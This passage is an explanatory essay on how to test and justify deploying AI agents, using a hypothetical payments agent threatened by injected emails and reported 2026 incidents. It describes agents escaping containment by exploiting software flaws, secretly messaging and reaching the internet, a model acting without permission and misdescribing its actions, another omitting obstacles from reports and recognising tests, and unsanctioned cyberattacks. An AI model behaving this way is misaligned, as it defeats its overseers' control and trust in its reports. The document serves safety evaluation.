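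Scripted proposals also help against this danger, because they test the gate regardless of why the model proposes a payment. But OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting flaws in the software meant to contain them. Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof applies to such attacks, and scripted payments don't test it. To test it, testers need a capable agent or a human expert to attack the gate itself, inside an environment that can contain them.

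### Breaches that nobody notices

A company can report only the breaches it detects. OpenAI's timeline dates the first message between agents to 12 May and the security alert that led to the discovery to 19 July, 68 days later. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules. In early July, the people handling an outage of the shared service did not understand what that activity meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs.

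OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, so readers have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the first weeks.

AISI's security team was quicker, noticing the unsanctioned activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and stopping all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general network monitoring, which had flagged an agent's use of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent using only ordinary connections would not have triggered it. AISI is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

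If organisations that were testing for dangerous behaviour could miss it for days or weeks, an accounts department could also miss a few diverted payments. Hidden text makes this more likely. About 87% of the web injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected are invisible to people who open the page, so a clerk who checks the page after a strange payment may find nothing wrong.

### A quiet month and a strong gate

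Suppose the payments agent has handled a million tasks in its first month and nobody has found a theft. By the rule of three, the company can be 95% confident that thefts will average at most three a month, if conditions stay the same and it would have noticed every theft. If it notices only half of them, the limit is six a month.

This is a useful deployment metric, but it is weak evidence about the gate, because the gate may have stopped a hundred attacks or there may have been no attacks to stop. To tell which, the company has to count the hostile emails that achieved nothing, which nobody has a reason to investigate. A filter can find some of them, but a company that counts only what its filter recognises will miss unfamiliar attacks.

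A quiet period can also end for reasons unrelated to the gate. Google expects attackers to weigh the effort and expense of an attack against its benefits. Until recently, injections were difficult to write and AI systems often couldn't carry out a malicious order reliably. Agents have since become more capable, which makes them more valuable targets, and attackers can use their own agents to reduce the effort and expense. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are already developing injection tools aimed at agents. A payments agent that handles small bills for one company may attract no attackers, but if a thousand companies use the same agent, one working attack is worth much more.

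### How long a clean record takes

Suppose the designers want to show from use alone that fewer than 1 in 10,000 attacks succeed. With no breaches, the rule of three requires about 30,000 hostile encounters. At a million tasks a month, the time this takes depends on exposure:

| Share of tasks with hostile content | Hostile encounters per month | Time to reach 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 250 years |
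| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 25 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.5 years |

The company with the fewest attackers has the least chance of proving that its gate resists them. Even 30,000 encounters would be enough only if none led to a breach, and a single breach raises the requirement to about 47,000. A system that only just meets the target has a 95% chance of at least one breach in 30,000 encounters. To have a 90% chance of none, its true breach rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000.

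These figures also depend on the encounters being independent. The encounters would not be independent if most of the emails came from a few dozen templates, as most web injections do.

Littlewood and Strigini described the general difficulty in a 1993 paper on software that needs extremely high reliability, such as flight controls. Showing from operating experience alone that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours would take billions of hours of operation. They also concluded that someone who starts with no firm opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for a certain time without failure should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failure. For the payments agent, 30,000 clean encounters would make another 30,000 clean ones about as likely as not. Greater confidence would require other evidence, such as a proof about the gate.

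All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. *Agents of Chaos* upgraded its agents' software during a trial of only two weeks. A company that needs two and a half years of encounters will probably change its model several times before it has them, and each change casts doubt on the earlier record. How much of the record still counts depends on what changed. If the gate, its policy and every route to the bank are the same as before, the company can still use past encounters in which the gate blocked a forbidden payment. Encounters in which the old model ignored the email are weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

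## How should probe results inform a decision to deploy?

The payments company can't wait years for a field record, so it has to decide whether to release the agent based on test results, an argument about the gate's structure and the limits it can put on the agent. If testers can repeatedly make the agent pay a stranger, that alone is a good reason to hold the release, but the company needs more than failed probes to justify going ahead.

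### Why the two results have different uses

Kaur derives a rule for deciding whether to deploy from the harm each kind of mistake would cause. Let L be the harm from releasing a flawed system divided by the harm from needlessly delaying a sound one. Releasing is the better choice only if the odds that the system is flawed are at most 1 to L.

Suppose deploying a flawed payments gate would cost the company 100 times as much as a needless delay. Deployment is then justified only if the odds of a flaw are 1 to 100 or lower. If a probe pack breaks 90% of flawed designs and 10% of sound ones, a clean run lowers even odds only to 1 to 9, which is still about eleven times too high. Two independent clean campaigns of that quality would lower the odds to 1 to 81, just short of the threshold, and a third would be enough.

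If a flawed release cost only five times as much as a delay, a single clean run would satisfy the rule. But the company would still need other sources for the costs, the starting odds and the pack's catch rate, so the clean result alone would not justify the release. "Flawed" also covers only the dangers the testers had in mind.

A reproduced failure needs much less support. Kaur calculates that if a test procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system can do the harm at all by 1/ε. If ε is 1%, the factor is 100. A clean run barely changes those odds when failures are rare.

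Not every failure should stop a release. The testers first have to rule out an oracle error, and some failures do little harm. Delaying a release also has risks, because clerks who keep paying bills by hand make mistakes and fall for fraud too.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle long tasks with little supervision. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in internal tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately. It had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI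 shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but that the original press report didn't name the evaluations. Without the names and counts, outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was. This missing information matters less for a decision to hold the model back than it would for a decision to release it. If OpenAI misread the two results, it delayed a product by some weeks, whereas a mistaken release would have exposed users to the fault.

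OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The company had resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report on the model, known as the system card, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of recognising tests.

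These comparisons are with GPT-6, not GPT-6.1, so they don't show whether the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 are gone. The omitted obstacles look like a milder form of one of those faults. Besides using test scores, OpenAI expanded its monitoring for unauthorised behaviour and planned to give the version with the fewest cybersecurity refusals only to a small approved group.

The tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released at the start of September, show how a clean result can mislead. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. But in AISI's own simulated cybersecurity tasks, run with OpenAI's standard safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on the software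 supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as Eastern Eye reports in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

Both sets of figures can be correct, because the tasks differ. AISI also notes that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. But the models rank in opposite order on the two tests, and a reader who saw only the 0% figure could have concluded that the problem was solved.

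### What a report on a probe run should contain

Developers rarely publish enough detail for readers to judge a result. In a preliminary review of nine public safety disclosures, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful cases and trials. None gave the information needed to adjust for similar prompts.

Kaur proposes a template that testers fill in once for each kind of harm and each model. It asks for the threat model, the trial unit, the counts, the clustering, the upper bounds, the test's catch rate on a system known to be flawed, and the claim that follows. A report on an agent safety architecture also needs the attacker's budget, a control run without the gate, the false blocks and the version of every component. For the payments agent, with an invented version date and count of false blocks, the report could look like this:

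| Entry | Payments agent |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Model, gate, policy and supplier register as of 1 September |
| Threat model | An outsider who wants money and can email the accounts department |
| Attacker's knowledge and budget | Knows roughly how the company pays bills, but not the gate's rules; one fixed email per probe, no feedback |
| Authors of the attacks | The gate's designers |
| Trial unit | One email, run once |
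| Rule for success | The simulated bank's ledger shows a transfer to an account outside the register |
| Successes | 0 of 120 |
| Clustering | 12 families of 10 variants; correlation within families unknown |
| 95% upper bound | 2.5% if all 120 are independent, 22% if each family stands or falls together |
| Control run | 90 of the 120 succeeded with the gate switched off |
| Seeded faults | The pack caught 18 of 20 faulty gates; its false-alarm rate on sound gates is unknown |
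| False blocks | 6 of 80 legitimate payments, all to new suppliers |
| Not tested | Attackers who revise their emails; fraud by registered suppliers |

These results don't support an advertising claim such as "Our agent blocks 100% of attacks and is ready for secure payments." The control run contradicts the claim about blocking, since 30 of the emails failed without the gate. The claim also covers attacks that the run didn't test, and the people deploying the agent have to judge whether it is ready.

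The table supports a longer statement: "In the 1 September version, none of the 120 fixed emails led to a transfer to an account outside the supplier register, while 90 of them did with the gate switched off. We did not test attackers who revise their emails."

A pack of this size can't verify some targets, such as a success rate below 1 in 10,000. Kaur's template has an entry where the tester states that clean results can't certify such a claim at a feasible scale and names the other evidence for it. For the payments agent, that evidence would be the argument that the gate never reads the email.

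### Whether others can reconstruct the run

Readers of such a table still have to trust that the harness recorded what happened. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes scoring whether someone could reconstruct the decisions behind a result from the surviving records. The score covers eight properties, such as what the agent did, who authorised it, which version of the policy applied, what a monitor saw, and whether the records contain cues from which the model could have inferred it was in a test.

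Each property has a fixed list of required records, and its score is the share of them that the tester kept and can tie to the decision. For a permission, the list has four items: the requested action, the verdict, the rule behind the verdict, and the person or system on whose authority the agent acted. If the payments harness stores only the requested payment and the word "blocked", the permission scores 0.5.

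A whole claim's score is the lowest score among the properties it depends on, so detailed records of one property can't make up for missing records of another. The payments claim would therefore score at most 0.5. If a second harness reported the same 0 of 120 with every record in place, its claim would score 1. Solozobov calls the difference, here 0.5, the overclaim gap.

Solozobov tried a simpler version with twelve checks on existing records. Four inputs that looked alike scored between 0.458 and 0.833, and none contained enough information to replay the agent's decisions under changed conditions. The evidence is still thin because the records come from only one real evaluation harness and some generic logs. The released tool also averages its checks instead of taking the lowest, so the average can obscure a single missing record.

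A high score would not mean that the agent is safe, because a perfectly documented run of 120 weak attack emails would also get full marks. The proposal is most useful as an entry condition, meaning that the company shouldn't count a result in favour of release if the records can't support the claim.

### Stronger evidence and what it costs

The easiest improvement is to write down the decision rule before the run. Kaur wants testers to register the kinds of harm, the failure rates they aim to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria in advance. The payments company could decide that any transfer to an unregistered account holds the release, and that more than ten false blocks in 80 legitimate payments requires changes to the gate. This leaves less flexibility, so a strict rule may delay a release over a harmless oddity. Testers will still need judgement when a probe reveals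 a danger nobody had listed.

Attacks that the designers have never seen are better evidence than attacks they could tune the gate against. Someone outside the design team could write four of the 12 families and keep them secret until the final run. They should hold back whole families, because a designer who has seen nine forged notes from the finance director can easily guess the tenth. This leaves the designers with fewer attacks to debug with, and each family can serve as an unseen test only once. After that it is an ordinary regression test, and somebody has to write a new family to replace it. Kaur suggests that independent bodies maintain such collections and control access to them.

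Independent testers may examine parts of the system that the developer's own tests don't cover. For example, the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, includes a benchmark that asks an agent to get around the screening DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The system refused every request with OpenAI's full production safeguards on, but an early version of the model refused only 2.1% with the separate biological filters off. Previous pre-release models had refused every request under the same conditions.

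A test of the complete system would have missed the loss of one of its two layers. OpenAI changed the model after SecureBio reported the problem, and the new version refused every request even without the filters. Since OpenAI knew by then which task had failed, the retest is good evidence that the fault is gone on this task, but weaker evidence about similar tasks.

SecureBio's work took 18 days and required OpenAI to supply versions of the model that the public can't use. SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Outside testers also don't always agree. thezvi notes that OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress since GPT-6, while another outside group found large improvements and SecureBio found a mixture.

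The early GPT-6.2 version is also a reason to run a new attack campaign after each change, because a result from the previous model would have been wrong about it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and then attacked the model again with its latest automated attackers. The payments company can automate the reruns, but a new campaign may take an expert a week or more. The company could rerun the old probes after every change and use the expert only for changes to the gate, its policy, the agent's tools or the model.

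### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides that claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants, and AI researchers have adapted the idea since 2024.

For the payments agent, the top-level claim might be that fraud through the agent will cost the company less than 50,000 euros a year while it pays registered suppliers under the current policy. Several kinds of evidence would support it:

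- The gate's structure ensures that no email can send money to an account outside the register. Probes test the premises, for example by looking for a second route to the bank or for payments that the gate misreads.
- The agent can't edit the register, and the bank itself refuses more than 10,000 euros of the agent's payments in a day.
- A clerk compares the previous day's payments with deliveries each morning and can stop the agent.
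- The agent starts with ten suppliers, and the company adds more only after a month in which the clerk has found no unexplained payment.

The probes therefore don't have to predict how many thefts will occur. Other parts of the argument cover dangers that the gate can't stop. For example, if a registered supplier bills for goods that never arrived, the gate allows the payment, but the clerk should notice the missing delivery the next morning. By then the supplier can have taken at most about two days' payments, or 20,000 euros, whatever the attack success rate. Two such frauds in a year would be consistent with the claim, but three might not be.

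The argument depends on its parts being independent. If the clerk checks account numbers against the same register as the gate, anyone who corrupts the register defeats both checks. Kaur describes a similar problem with tests of a live model. If a model adopts the same cautious strategy whenever it suspects it is being tested, it can pass five different evaluations for the same reason, so adding up the results would overstate the evidence. Kaur hopes that limits on what each piece of evidence can prove could eventually be combined into a limit for the whole case, but hasn't worked out how to combine them and doubts that the idea will fit real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments.

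Staged release limits the damage an agent can do while the company learns how it behaves. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a group of testers first, and combined this with monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. But a stage provides evidence only if someone has decided what findings would end it. If the payments company adds suppliers every month regardless of what the clerk finds, the stages only slow the release.

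### Readiness scores

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* turns the deployment decision into a score, with red-team results as one input among several. Its ProofAgent Index rates an agent from 0 to 100 on its behaviour under test, the quality of its instructions and other context, its compliance with laws and policies, and the organisation's control over it. By default, the index multiplies the four ratings and takes the fourth root, which penalises a weak area more than an ordinary average does. An agent with three ratings of 95 and one of 20 scores 64, while the ordinary average of its ratings is 76.

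An agent with a critical safety failure or a breach of its tool permissions can't get a positive verdict, regardless of its score or other ratings. Missing evidence also blocks the release until somebody supplies it. No single good rating can secure a release the way one serious finding can stop it, which matches the asymmetry between failures and clean runs.

But such a framework may make weak evidence look official. Suppose the payments company enters its clean run as a perfect behaviour rating and adds complete paperwork for the other three. The index could return "Ready", and a manager who sees only that word won't learn that the attacks were static, that the gate's designers wrote them, or that the upper bound may be 22%. The index's validation is also limited, because it checks whether low scores go with failures on unseen tests from the same harness, not with breaches in use. Its author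 is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, the company behind the index. The paper says that a high score doesn't mean an agent will never fail.

The worry applies mainly to favourable verdicts, because a total score or a "Ready" label can make a weak test look strong in a way that a list of conditions that block a release can't. The payments company would do well to keep the blocking rules, drop the total score and give whoever approves the release the full table of results.

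### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Article 55 does not set a maximum attack success rate.

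The duty under Article 55 falls on the model provider. A company that rents a model and builds a payments agent around it would not normally have that duty, and the provider's tests can't cover a gate the provider has never seen.
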